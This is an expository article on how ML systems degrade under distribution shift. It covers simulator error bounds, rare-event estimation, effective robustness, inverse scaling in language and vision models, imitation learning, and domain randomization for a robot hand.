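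Let P(s′ | s) be the true probability that the policy leads from s to s′, and let P̂(s′ | s) be the simulator's version. Assume that the simulator has the rewards right and that its transition error is at most d at every state and action. The error here is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P̂ give to any event. The true and predicted values each equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

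V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) V̂(s′)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the immediate reward. Adding and subtracting γ Σ P(s′ | s) V̂(s′) then splits the difference into two parts:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V̂(s′)

Let Δ be the largest gap between V and V̂ at any state. The part that contains V(s′) − V̂(s′) is an average of such gaps, so it is at most γΔ. In the other part, the simulator puts at most a share d of the probability in the wrong place, and each misplaced share can change the value by at most 1/(1 − γ). Therefore

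Δ ≤ γΔ + γd/(1 − γ)

and solving for Δ gives

Δ ≤ γd/(1 − γ)²

The denominator is squared because a wrong transition can happen at any step and affect all later rewards. Reward errors matter much less. When γ = 0.99, if every simulated reward is off by 0.01, that adds at most 1 to the error, whereas a transition error of 0.01 adds up to 99.

That figure of 99 out of 100 promises almost nothing, but part of it comes from the method of proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual derivation lets a further share d of the probability go wrong at every step, even after the total exceeds 100%. They instead track the share on which the simulator and the world still agree, which is at least (1 − d)ᵗ after t steps. With correct rewards, this gives

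Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d))

The table compares the two bounds at γ = 0.99, where no value can exceed 100.

| Transition error d | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

This bound cannot be improved under these assumptions, because a simple case reaches it exactly. In one world, an agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the other, it has a probability d at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward and has no exit. When d is 1%, the agent loses about half the value.

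Lobel and Parr show that if a developer uses the simulator to choose the policy as well as to evaluate it, the best policy in the simulator can fall short of the best policy in the real world by up to twice the value error. At d = 0.001, the loss can be as much as 18 out of 100.

### Why the guarantee stops at a gap

The lemma also applies if the world changes after training, with P̂ as the old behaviour and P as the new. It therefore guarantees gradual degradation as long as the change is small at every state and action. But at a gap, the error is large. Suppose a policy's first action is to drive a robot onto a frozen lake, and the simulator doesn't represent ice that breaks. The simulator predicts a reward of 1 at every step, for a value of 100. In reality the ice breaks, and the robot receives 1 for the first step and nothing afterwards. The prediction is off by 99, even if the simulator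 is right about every other transition.

One version of the lemma weights each error by how often the policy encounters it. A generalisation in *MoMA* (2024) expresses the value gap exactly as an average over the states the policy visits in the real environment, with earlier visits counting for more. The average transition error over those visits, weighted in the same way, can therefore replace d in the original bound. For the robot, the first step has a weight of 1% and a transition error of 1, so the average is 0.01 and the limit is again 99. If only one run in a thousand began on the ice, the limit would fall to about 0.1, but the robot would still be lost in that run, and the reward scale might not reflect how serious that loss is.

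Kearns and Singh, who introduced the lemma, used it with an explicit exception for unfamiliar states. Their learning algorithm treats a state as known only after trying every action there many times. It merges all other states into a single state with no reward and no exit, and the guarantee of accuracy applies only to this reduced world. In their analysis, the number of tries needed for a state to count as known grows with the fourth power of the required precision, so halving the tolerated error takes 16 times as many tries.

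Developers rarely have such a guarantee for a learned simulator. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the maximum error over all states and actions is hard to keep low or even to assess in practice. Developers can measure the average error on the data they collected, but RL then changes which states the policy visits. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) observe in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to exploit repeatedly. If the error makes a bad action appear to earn a high reward, more training in the simulator makes the policy more likely to choose it.

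Their remedy is to look for policies whose predicted and actual results differ most, and to collect real data where those policies go. They tested this using four simple simulated control tasks as the real environment. Policies trained only in the resulting simulators did almost as well as possible on all four tasks, while policies failed on three when a standard method was used to collect data and fit the simulator. But the improved method took a million steps in the environment itself, so it can correct errors only in situations that the environment contains and the search reaches.

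### Estimating failures and situations not yet seen

A record of use without failures can put an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A rate close to that limit would still mean about seven failures in the 7,000 dark-signal crossings that Waymo's cars made in one day.

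The rule assumes the trials are independent. If weather causes the failures and the 3,000 trials took place on only 30 days, they provide evidence closer to that of 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 10%. The limit also applies only to the average failure rate. If 30 of the 3,000 trials involved fog, the limit for fog alone is about 10%. Updating the model weakens the evidence because the trials tested the earlier version.

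The rule also assumes that future trials come from the same distribution as past ones. Suppose the system's failure rate in each situation stays the same and only the frequency of the situations changes. If no situation becomes more than ten times as common, the overall failure rate can't rise more than tenfold, so the limit goes from 0.1% to 1%. But if a situation that never arose in the trials becomes common, there is no such factor, so the clean record gives no limit on the failure rate.

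A different calculation estimates how often new situations will turn up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while working on German ciphers during the Second World War. Suppose an operator sorts 10,000 records into types of situation and finds 120 types that occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next record will be of a new type is

120 / 10,000 = 1.2%

Of the 10,000 records, 120 are the only example of their type, so if any one of them were removed, its type would not appear among the other 9,999. If the records are independent draws from one distribution, each was equally likely to come last, so this 1.2% share estimates the chance that the next record will be of a new type. At that rate, the chance of at least one new type in the next 100 records is about 70%.

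*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n, where n is the number of records. For 10,000 records, this is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, though it can be much smaller for a particular distribution. The probability of very rare situations is harder to estimate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator can keep its error small relative to the true probability for every distribution, however many records there are. For example, if no type occurs exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, but a one-in-a-million situation may still be missing from the log.

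The result also depends on how the operator defines a type. If a type includes the exact time and position, every record is unique and the estimate is 100%. If the only types are "day" and "night", it is probably zero. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the method to records compared by distance instead of sorted into types. A record then counts as new if it is further from every other record than a distance the operator chooses. Neither version shows whether the model can handle the new situation.

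The estimate can be too low if the records aren't independent. If one unusual incident produces five log entries, its type is no longer counted among those that occur exactly once. A change in conditions can cause a larger error, because the estimate applies only to further records from the same distribution. A log of summer driving might give an estimate of 1.2%, but on the first day of snow almost every record could be of a new type.

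## How much a larger model helps

A larger model usually does better than a smaller one in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Its higher score in fog, for instance, may therefore reflect only a general gain in accuracy. To find out whether size makes degradation more graceful, a tester has to separate that general gain from any reduction in how much accuracy the model loses when conditions change.

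### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses two image classifiers to illustrate the problem. The first gets 80% right on ordinary test images and 75% on images from a shifted distribution. The second gets 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate under the shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

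Their solution is to compare each model with what standard models of the same ordinary accuracy achieve under the shift. Effective robustness is the difference:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f in ordinary conditions, acc₂(f) is its accuracy under the shift, and β(x) is the accuracy expected under the shift from a standard model whose ordinary accuracy is x. To estimate β, Taori and colleagues plot acc₂ against acc₁ for many standard models and fit a line. The trend is straight only on a stretched scale, such as the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, because accuracy can't go above 100%.

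Suppose a shift halves the odds of a correct answer for every standard model. A model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, or 66.7% accuracy.

| Ordinary accuracy | Expected accuracy under the shift | Drop in points | Retention | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66.7% | 13.3 | 83% | 1.67 times |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 | 91% | 1.82 times |
| 95% | 90.5% | 4.5 | 95% | 1.90 times |
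| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 | 99% | 1.98 times |

Against this baseline, the first classifier has an effective robustness of 75 − 66.7, or about +8 points, and the second has 76 − 81.8, or about −6. Every model in the table has an effective robustness of zero, but the more accurate ones have a smaller drop and higher retention, so a developer could truthfully report that the better models degrade less. By the measure in the last column, however, they degrade more, because the shift comes closer to doubling the number of errors as ordinary accuracy rises.

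Higher accuracy under the shift benefits a user whatever its cause. Effective robustness shows whether anything other than general accuracy produced it. A positive score doesn't guarantee a useful model, because a method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both the original and the shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method produces. Models trained to resist deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames. But for ResNet-50 models, this training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by 8.5 points on average.

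### Accuracy on the line

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models built to recognise the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. One of their robustness tests used ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. A model's accuracy on the original test set predicted its accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Newer network designs did better on both sets, but hardly any did better on ImageNetV2 than predicted from their accuracy on the original set.

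Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended this to more than 3,000 trained models and several other kinds of image. They fitted a straight line after transforming each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution:

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + b

The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNetV2 and 99.0% on small photographs with artificial fog. It also explained 98.4% on satellite images from later years, where models were scored by their accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. So the pattern does not always result from averaging over easy cases.

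In experiments by Miller and colleagues, a larger model did better under the shift by about as much as its ordinary accuracy predicted. They varied model size within each family, trained networks on between 1% and 80% of one training set, and evaluated others after every pass through the data. Model size, training time and the amount of data all changed accuracy, but the models stayed on the same line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under the shift. Even old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training images, fell on that line.

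This pattern is much more regular than the bound from Ben-David and colleagues requires, since that bound allows large differences between models with the same source error. But some shifts break the pattern. Models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals used in training ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on tissue samples from a new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. Adding random noise to the small photographs also weakened the pattern.

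The line relating accuracy in ordinary conditions to accuracy under a shift can even slope downwards. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that incorrect training labels combined with irrelevant features can make the models that are better in ordinary conditions worse under a shift. A model might memorise the wrong labels using features that are harmless in training but interfere with its predictions if they behave differently after the shift. It is therefore worth checking the line on each shift before using it to predict a larger model's performance.

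### Image models and more varied data

In the tests by Taori and colleagues, the models that most often exceeded the accuracy predicted from their ImageNet scores were those trained on much more data. The gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A model trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, and one trained on 300 million images had 1.1 points, but a different network trained on the same 300 million images scored −0.23. On a test made of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, the gains from extra data reached 29 points, presumably because large image collections contain many such renditions and ImageNet has few.

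To test whether the quantity of data alone was responsible, Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, some as small as one thirty-second. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 didn't change. They acknowledge that this might not hold for datasets much larger than ImageNet.

*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) is more favourable to larger models. It used synthetic scenes to vary an object's position, rotation and size one at a time. Networks became less sensitive to all three as the pre-training set grew, and a larger network was more robust than ResNet-50. For position, the extra data also helped the larger network more. These comparisons measure sensitivity to one particular change, so the results can improve even when a model's accuracy under a broader shift is only what its accuracy on the original distribution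 predicts.

CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned web images, brought much larger gains on natural shifts. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with written category names, which is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples from the test's own training set. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot models shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted data by up to 75%. CLIP's accuracy fell by about 6 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 for most earlier models.

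CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their source, the captions used in training, the written category names used in testing, and the training objective that matches images with captions. The paper did not test model size because CLIP's developers had already found that size did not affect their models' robustness.

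To isolate the effect of captions on robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one network on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary category labels. The network trained with captions stayed roughly on the line for ImageNet models, so the captions hadn't made it more robust. In another experiment, they used 15 million Flickr images and replaced the language model with a simple search for category names in the captions, which matched the performance of CLIP-style training on the same images.

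"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" attributes CLIP's robustness mainly to its more diverse training distribution. Captions helped indirectly, because they let developers use a wide variety of web images without having people label them all consistently. If this is right, a developer who enlarges the network but keeps the data the same should expect higher accuracy but little extra effective robustness.

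The conclusion may not hold for strong models. The best caption-trained model in the ImageNet experiment reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and causes of robustness that matter little at that level might matter more at higher accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes the low accuracy in these experiments and treats the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

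A later test supports the view that CLIP's robustness comes from its training data. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that most of CLIP's robustness gains were on natural shifts, and that it generally did no better than standard models on the other kinds of change tested. Web data plausibly covers new cameras, places and styles better than it covers artificial interference.

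*LAION-C* (2025) argues that blur and digital corruption are now so common online that tests based on them often fall within the training distribution of web-trained models. It introduced new distortions, which were harder for these models than the older ones, particularly at high intensity. The best models still matched or beat the best human observers in a laboratory study with 11,400 trials. This is good evidence that modern image models can cope with some distortions they have rarely or never seen.

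### How fine-tuning can use up the gain

Most developers adapt a pre-trained model to their own task, which can remove some of its robustness. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) tracked pre-trained image models during fine-tuning. The models showed effective robustness partway through, but lost it by the time fine-tuning had converged. Before then, it was greater for larger, more diverse and more difficult datasets.

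Fine-tuning sometimes removes only part of a model's robustness advantage. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet were less robust than their zero-shot versions but kept a significant part of that advantage. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods and found only a slight decline on new domains after convergence. Updating the whole network gave the best peak result, 73%, while training only a final layer on fixed features gave 61%.

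Fine-tuning can lower a model's effective robustness without lowering its accuracy on new domains. Suppose it raises ordinary accuracy from 70% to 85%, while accuracy on new domains stays at 65%. If a standard model with 85% ordinary accuracy would be expected to score 74% on the new domains, the fine-tuned model's effective robustness is −9 percentage points. Developers should therefore plot both accuracies during fine-tuning and measure robustness on the finished model, since the pre-trained model's score may no longer apply.

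### When a learned habit is wrong

In most of these image tests, the correct response stayed the same. A dog in a drawing is still a dog, so what the model learned from photographs remains useful. But when a change makes the usual response wrong, better knowledge of what usually happens pushes the model towards the error.

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, made such a change using ordinary code. In the programming language Python, `len` gives the length of something and `print` displays it. One line of code can swap the two names, so that a programmer must write `print` to get a length. The swap is unusual but clear, and a person who knows Python can follow it.

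In one study, researchers took 1,000 functions from public code repositories and put a statement before each one that swapped two built-in names. They then calculated the probability that a language model gave to two versions of each function. The original was wrong because it ignored the swap, and the corrected version exchanged the names throughout. Every model they tested this way gave the wrong version a higher probability every time, for an accuracy of zero.

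Within two families of text models, OPT and the original GPT-3, larger models preferred the wrong version more strongly. Among models trained on code, this preference mostly stayed flat as size increased. CodeGen models with extra training on Python did worse than the multi-language models they came from, which suggests that more of the usual training can make this failure worse. Miceli-Barone and colleagues caution that some of the trends are statistically weak because each family had only a few sizes.

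Chat models had to choose between the two versions in a single question, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's models chose correctly in 10 to 18% of cases, with the larger one doing better. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were below 4%. Scores this far below chance suggest that the models consistently preferred the familiar version.

A simplified calculation shows how scale could make this worse and later better. Let h be the strength of the model's habit of using a name in the usual way, and e the weight it gives to the line announcing the swap. Suppose they combine as

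ln(P(wrong) / P(right)) = h − e

If a small model has h = 3 and e = 1, it assigns the wrong version about 7 times the probability of the right one. If a larger model has h = 5 and e = 2, the ratio rises to about 20. A still larger model with h = 6 and e = 8 assigns the right version about 7 times the probability of the wrong one. Both h and e rise with size, but the failure gets worse as long as h rises faster than e. Choosing the more probable version would give zero accuracy for the first two models and perfect accuracy for the third, so a test that recorded only accuracy would show no change until the reversal.

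Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025) repeated the two-way choice with newer models in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, with mixed results. Two small OpenAI models released after the original study, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, got 1.65% and 2.80% right, below the 3.35% of GPT-3.5. Asking them to reason in writing first raised their scores to only 1.90% and 14.35%. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to produce long reasoning before answering, scored 94.0% on a tenth of the test set.

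So the failure is not a fixed limit of language models. But the improvement can't be credited to size, because R1 was also trained differently and uses much more computation on each answer. Training models specifically to compare programs did not reliably help. It raised GPT-4o mini's score without written reasoning to 5.35% but left GPT-4.1 nano's almost unchanged.

### Inverse scaling and its reversals

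The name swap is a case of inverse scaling, where performance gets worse as models get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected text tasks with this property. The causes it identified include strong prior habits, imitation of undesirable patterns in the training text, and distractors, which are easier tasks that resemble the intended one. As an example of a strong prior habit, a model asked to end a famous proverb with an unusual word might write the usual word instead. A smaller model that never learned the proverb would not have this habit.

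*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on eleven of the prize tasks and found that the decline reversed on six. The calculation with h and e would produce this pattern. A decline over the available sizes is therefore poor evidence about how a much larger model would perform, but a developer may be choosing among models on the declining part of the curve.

Including one worked example in the instructions made all eleven trends U-shaped or flat. Adding intermediate reasoning steps made many of the U-shaped trends steadily upward. Someone had to write an example and reasoning suited to each task, which is practical for a known weakness but impossible for one that nobody foresaw.

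### Wrong answers in place of no answer

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied a different drawback of improving models. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting data. They asked each question in 15 natural wordings and collected about 4.2 million responses, which they classified as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals, evasions and text that didn't answer the question.

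More powerful models were correct more often and depended less on the wording of the question. But models fine-tuned to follow instructions avoided questions far less often and gave many wrong answers instead. Among models without this fine-tuning, the share of wrong answers rose considerably with training compute. Models also didn't reliably avoid hard questions more often than easy ones.

To see how a model can become both more accurate and more harmful, suppose a small model answers 20 questions out of 100 correctly, avoids 50 and gets 30 wrong. A larger one answers 50 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 45 wrong. If a wrong answer costs w, an avoidant one costs v and a correct one costs nothing, the change in total cost is

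(45w + 5v) − (30w + 50v) = 15w − 45v

The larger model is worse for the user whenever a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as no answer. That might be the case for someone checking drug doses but not for someone solving anagrams. Zhou and colleagues also track the share of unsuccessful responses that are wrong, i/(a + i), where i is the number of incorrect answers and a the number of avoidant ones. In this example, that share rises from 37.5% to 90%.

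The models were unreliable even on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the simplest questions. People were also poor at catching the errors. When study participants judged the models' answers, they accepted wrong answers as correct at an acceptably low rate only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check.

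The small models' avoidance doesn't show that they knew when to decline, because much of the avoidance in models without instruction training was text that couldn't be interpreted as an answer. Such text may do little harm, since a user can recognise it as nonsense and discard it. Fine-tuned models more often gave a reason connected with what they knew, which Zhou and colleagues regard as a positive but inconsistent trend.

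*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) concludes from the study that people assessing a service have to decide whether it is acceptable for the model to avoid answering, and whether their method of checking answers detects failure. They cannot determine either from the total number of correct answers. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that the pattern may come from developers' goals, since fine-tuning has usually penalised answers that hedge. If so, training that rewards appropriate refusals could change the pattern without making the model smaller.

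The newest model in the study dates from 2023, and the study left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to current models. Applying its three-way count to a new model would still show whether the model gives more wrong answers as well as more correct ones.

### Current models

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for inverse scaling in 19 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models came from four families and ranged from about 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. Each answered 29,386 questions from standard benchmarks, with extended reasoning turned off to isolate the effect of size.

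The largest model in each family was usually the best or nearly the best overall. For each type of question, the researchers compared every pair of models in a family by counting the questions that only one of the two got right. They called it inverse scaling if the smaller model was ahead by at least five questions, which happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%). The table shows some of the largest reversals.

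| Family and type of question | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, fitting a piece into a picture | 4 billion parameters: 84.0% | 32 billion: 62.0% |
| Molmo 2, fitting a piece into a picture | 4 billion: 79.3% | 8 billion: 58.7% |
| Gemma 3, particle motion and energy | 12 billion: 95.1% | 27 billion: 51.2% |

With so many comparisons, chance will produce some reversals, and the Gemma result comes from only about 41 questions. Just over a third of the 375 cases passed an uncorrected 5% threshold in significance tests that Saxena and colleagues describe as exploratory. The reversals on 13 types of question are more persuasive because they appeared in at least three of the four families. Size may not have caused every reversal, since models within a family can also differ in their training data and image-processing components.

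Most of the affected curves went up and down instead of falling steadily with size. A developer who has tested the smallest and largest models therefore can't assume that a middle-sized one will score between them. The questions came from ordinary benchmarks, so the results show uneven ability more directly than they show poor handling of situations the models were not trained for.

*The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (2025) tested similar models on altered images. Scores on original and mildly altered images rose greatly with model size up to a point, but were much lower for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. On images altered in less familiar ways, some models kept only about half their performance. The paper attributes this to the models relying more on world knowledge than on the image. If so, this would be another case of a learned habit overriding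 the input.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires a model to succeed consistently across slight variations of an instruction. For one type of instruction, GPT-5 scored 96.0% on ordinary accuracy and 88.0% on the stricter score, while Qwen3-32B scored 83.1% and 40.0%. This fits the general observation that stronger models are less sensitive to wording, but these two models differ in much more than size.

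Larger models may deteriorate faster within a single answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared models with a stronger reference model at each point in their responses. The larger models began with a smaller gap in knowledge but got worse more quickly as the response continued, and their mistakes more readily led to further mistakes. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its detailed figures cover models of up to 14 billion parameters. Its results are a reason to test long answers separately, but not yet a basis for predicting how frontier models behave.

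Extended reasoning might remove some of the reversals in vision-language models, as it probably did for the swapped names. But Saxena and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gema and colleagues, who constructed tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. A developer who relies on reasoning to correct a model's habits should therefore test the model at the reasoning length the product will use.

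Before moving to a larger model, a developer can check whether the usual response would still be right after each likely change. With a new camera or an unfamiliar style of drawing, it would be, and a larger model trained on more varied data has a good chance of closing the performance gap. If a function changes its name or a form reverses the meaning of a tick, the usual response would be wrong, and a larger model's stronger habit can widen the gap until the model gives enough weight to a notice of the change. The developer can test both models on the same questions, with and without that notice, and count separately the questions that only the smaller model gets right. If the larger model gains 60 correct answers and loses 20, it has a net gain of 40 but is worse for a user whose work consists of those 20.

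## How much reinforcement learning helps in games and robots

RL lets a policy practise recovering from its own mistakes, whereas a larger model still learns from the situations its developers collected. Theory can partly quantify RL's advantage over copying an expert. But this advantage applies to mistakes in a familiar task, and a robot or game-playing agent can also face conditions that its training environment never produces.

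### The cost of never practising recovery

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict an expert's action in the states that the expert visited. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a wrong action in such a state, and let the task last T steps, each costing at most 1 if it goes wrong. In the worst case, the first error takes the policy somewhere the expert never went, and every step from then on fails. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and spoils the remaining T − t + 1 steps. This is the informal argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), and it gives an expected cost of

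Σ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ (T − t + 1) ≈ ½εT²

when εT is small. The square appears because a longer task offers more chances for a first error and also leaves more steps to lose after it.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, avoid this by letting the learner act during training. In their method, DAgger, an expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The next version of the policy trains on all the states labelled so far, so ε becomes the error rate in states the learner itself reaches.

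The bound comes from comparing runs in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the task. Increasing t by one gives the learner one more action to choose. Its choice differs from the expert's with probability ε on average, and a wrong choice adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After T such increases the learner is doing the whole task, so its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

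The table compares the worst case for copying with this bound.

| Error rate per step | Steps | Expected cost if the policy never recovers | Bound with u = 1 | Bound with u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 37.2 | 1 | 5 |
| 1% | 200 | 114.3 | 2 | 10 |

At the lower error rate, doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the total loss for a policy that never recovers from a mistake, but only doubles the bound on the loss for a policy trained on the states it reaches itself.

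Practice limits the damage from errors only where recovery is possible, because u depends on the task. If an expert could undo a mistake within a few steps, u is small. If the mistake is driving off a cliff, even an expert can't undo it, so u is close to T and the bound is quadratic in T again.

RL also trains a policy on states it reaches itself, but with a reward instead of the expert's labels. The bound holds for any policy with error rate ε on the states it reaches, however it was trained. The bound doesn't guarantee that RL will achieve a low ε.

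Later theory has narrowed the gap between copying and practice. The quadratic bound on the copied policy's shortfall assumes that ε stays the same as tasks get longer, but longer demonstrations also contain more information. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse whole runs instead of single steps. They assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that training could in principle return the expert's policy, and that one set of parameters governs every step. If training penalises giving low probability to the expert's actions, the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a run is then roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. A departure reduces the reward by at most T, so the shortfall grows only linearly with task length. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game,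 the shortfall as a share of the possible reward did not grow with task length.

The theory is less favourable for robots, whose actions are usually continuous quantities such as force or angle, so their errors vary in size and can grow. If each step multiplied a deviation by 1.1, a deviation of 0.001 would reach about 14 after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that simple copied policies can suffer exponential growth in error even when the system is stable under the expert's control. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid this growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies, committing to several actions at a time and collecting data beyond the expert's usual path. The walking robot of Foster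 and colleagues also had continuous actions but showed no such growth, so exponential growth is not certain and has to be tested for.

### More levels of the same game

"More RL" can mean more training steps in one environment, more environments of the same kind, or wider variation in an environment's properties. Developers often report only the total number of steps, which doesn't show which of these increased.

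Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of training environments while keeping the number of training steps fixed. They built Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates an almost unlimited supply of levels. For each game, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Every agent trained for 200 million steps, so one with 100 levels averaged 2 million steps on each, while one with 10,000 levels averaged 20,000.

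Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain number also improved performance on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to easier levels preparing the agent for harder ones.

They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, sending an agent back to the first level whenever it failed. The agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Although their training scores rose steadily, their performance on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

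Cobbe and colleagues also trained three sizes of one network on 500 levels, the largest with about 16 times as many parameters as the smallest. The larger networks did better on new levels, though the gains varied between games.

In Procgen, the same program generates the training and test levels, so even a perfect test score doesn't show how an agent would handle features the designers left out of the program.

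### Wider variation and the Rubik's Cube hand

Domain randomization tries to cover what a simulator gets wrong. Developers vary friction, lighting, weight and other properties widely during training so that the real world is more likely to fall within the range. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known early success, an OpenAI robot hand trained entirely in simulation.

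Their method, automatic domain randomization, sets the ranges as training proceeds:

1. Each simulated property starts at a single value, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. The program sets one property to an end of its current range, draws the others at random, and measures how well the policy does.
3. If average performance is above an upper threshold, that end of the range moves outwards by a fixed amount. If it is below a lower threshold, the end moves inwards.

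By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with about 9.8 on Earth.

Akkaya and colleagues first tested the method on an easier task, turning a block to a series of target orientations. The table shows the average number of successes in a row, capped at 50. The simulated tests used the manually chosen ranges, and each result on the real hand comes from ten trials.

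| Training | Time | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manually chosen ranges | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, early | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic ranges, middle | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic ranges, late | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest run | Longer, with more compute | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two policies with 13.8 days of training differ only in how the ranges were set. The manual ranges looked slightly better in simulation, but the automatic ranges produced five times as many successes on the real hand. Ten trials is a small sample, but the difference is nearly three standard errors. The improvement from the early to the late snapshot is harder to interpret, because training time and the width of the ranges increased together.

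The comparison is somewhat unfair to manual randomization, because the team had not adjusted the ranges after modifying the hand. An older policy averaged 18.8 successes on the earlier equipment but only 4.0 on the modified version, which suggests that manually chosen ranges can need readjusting when the hardware changes.

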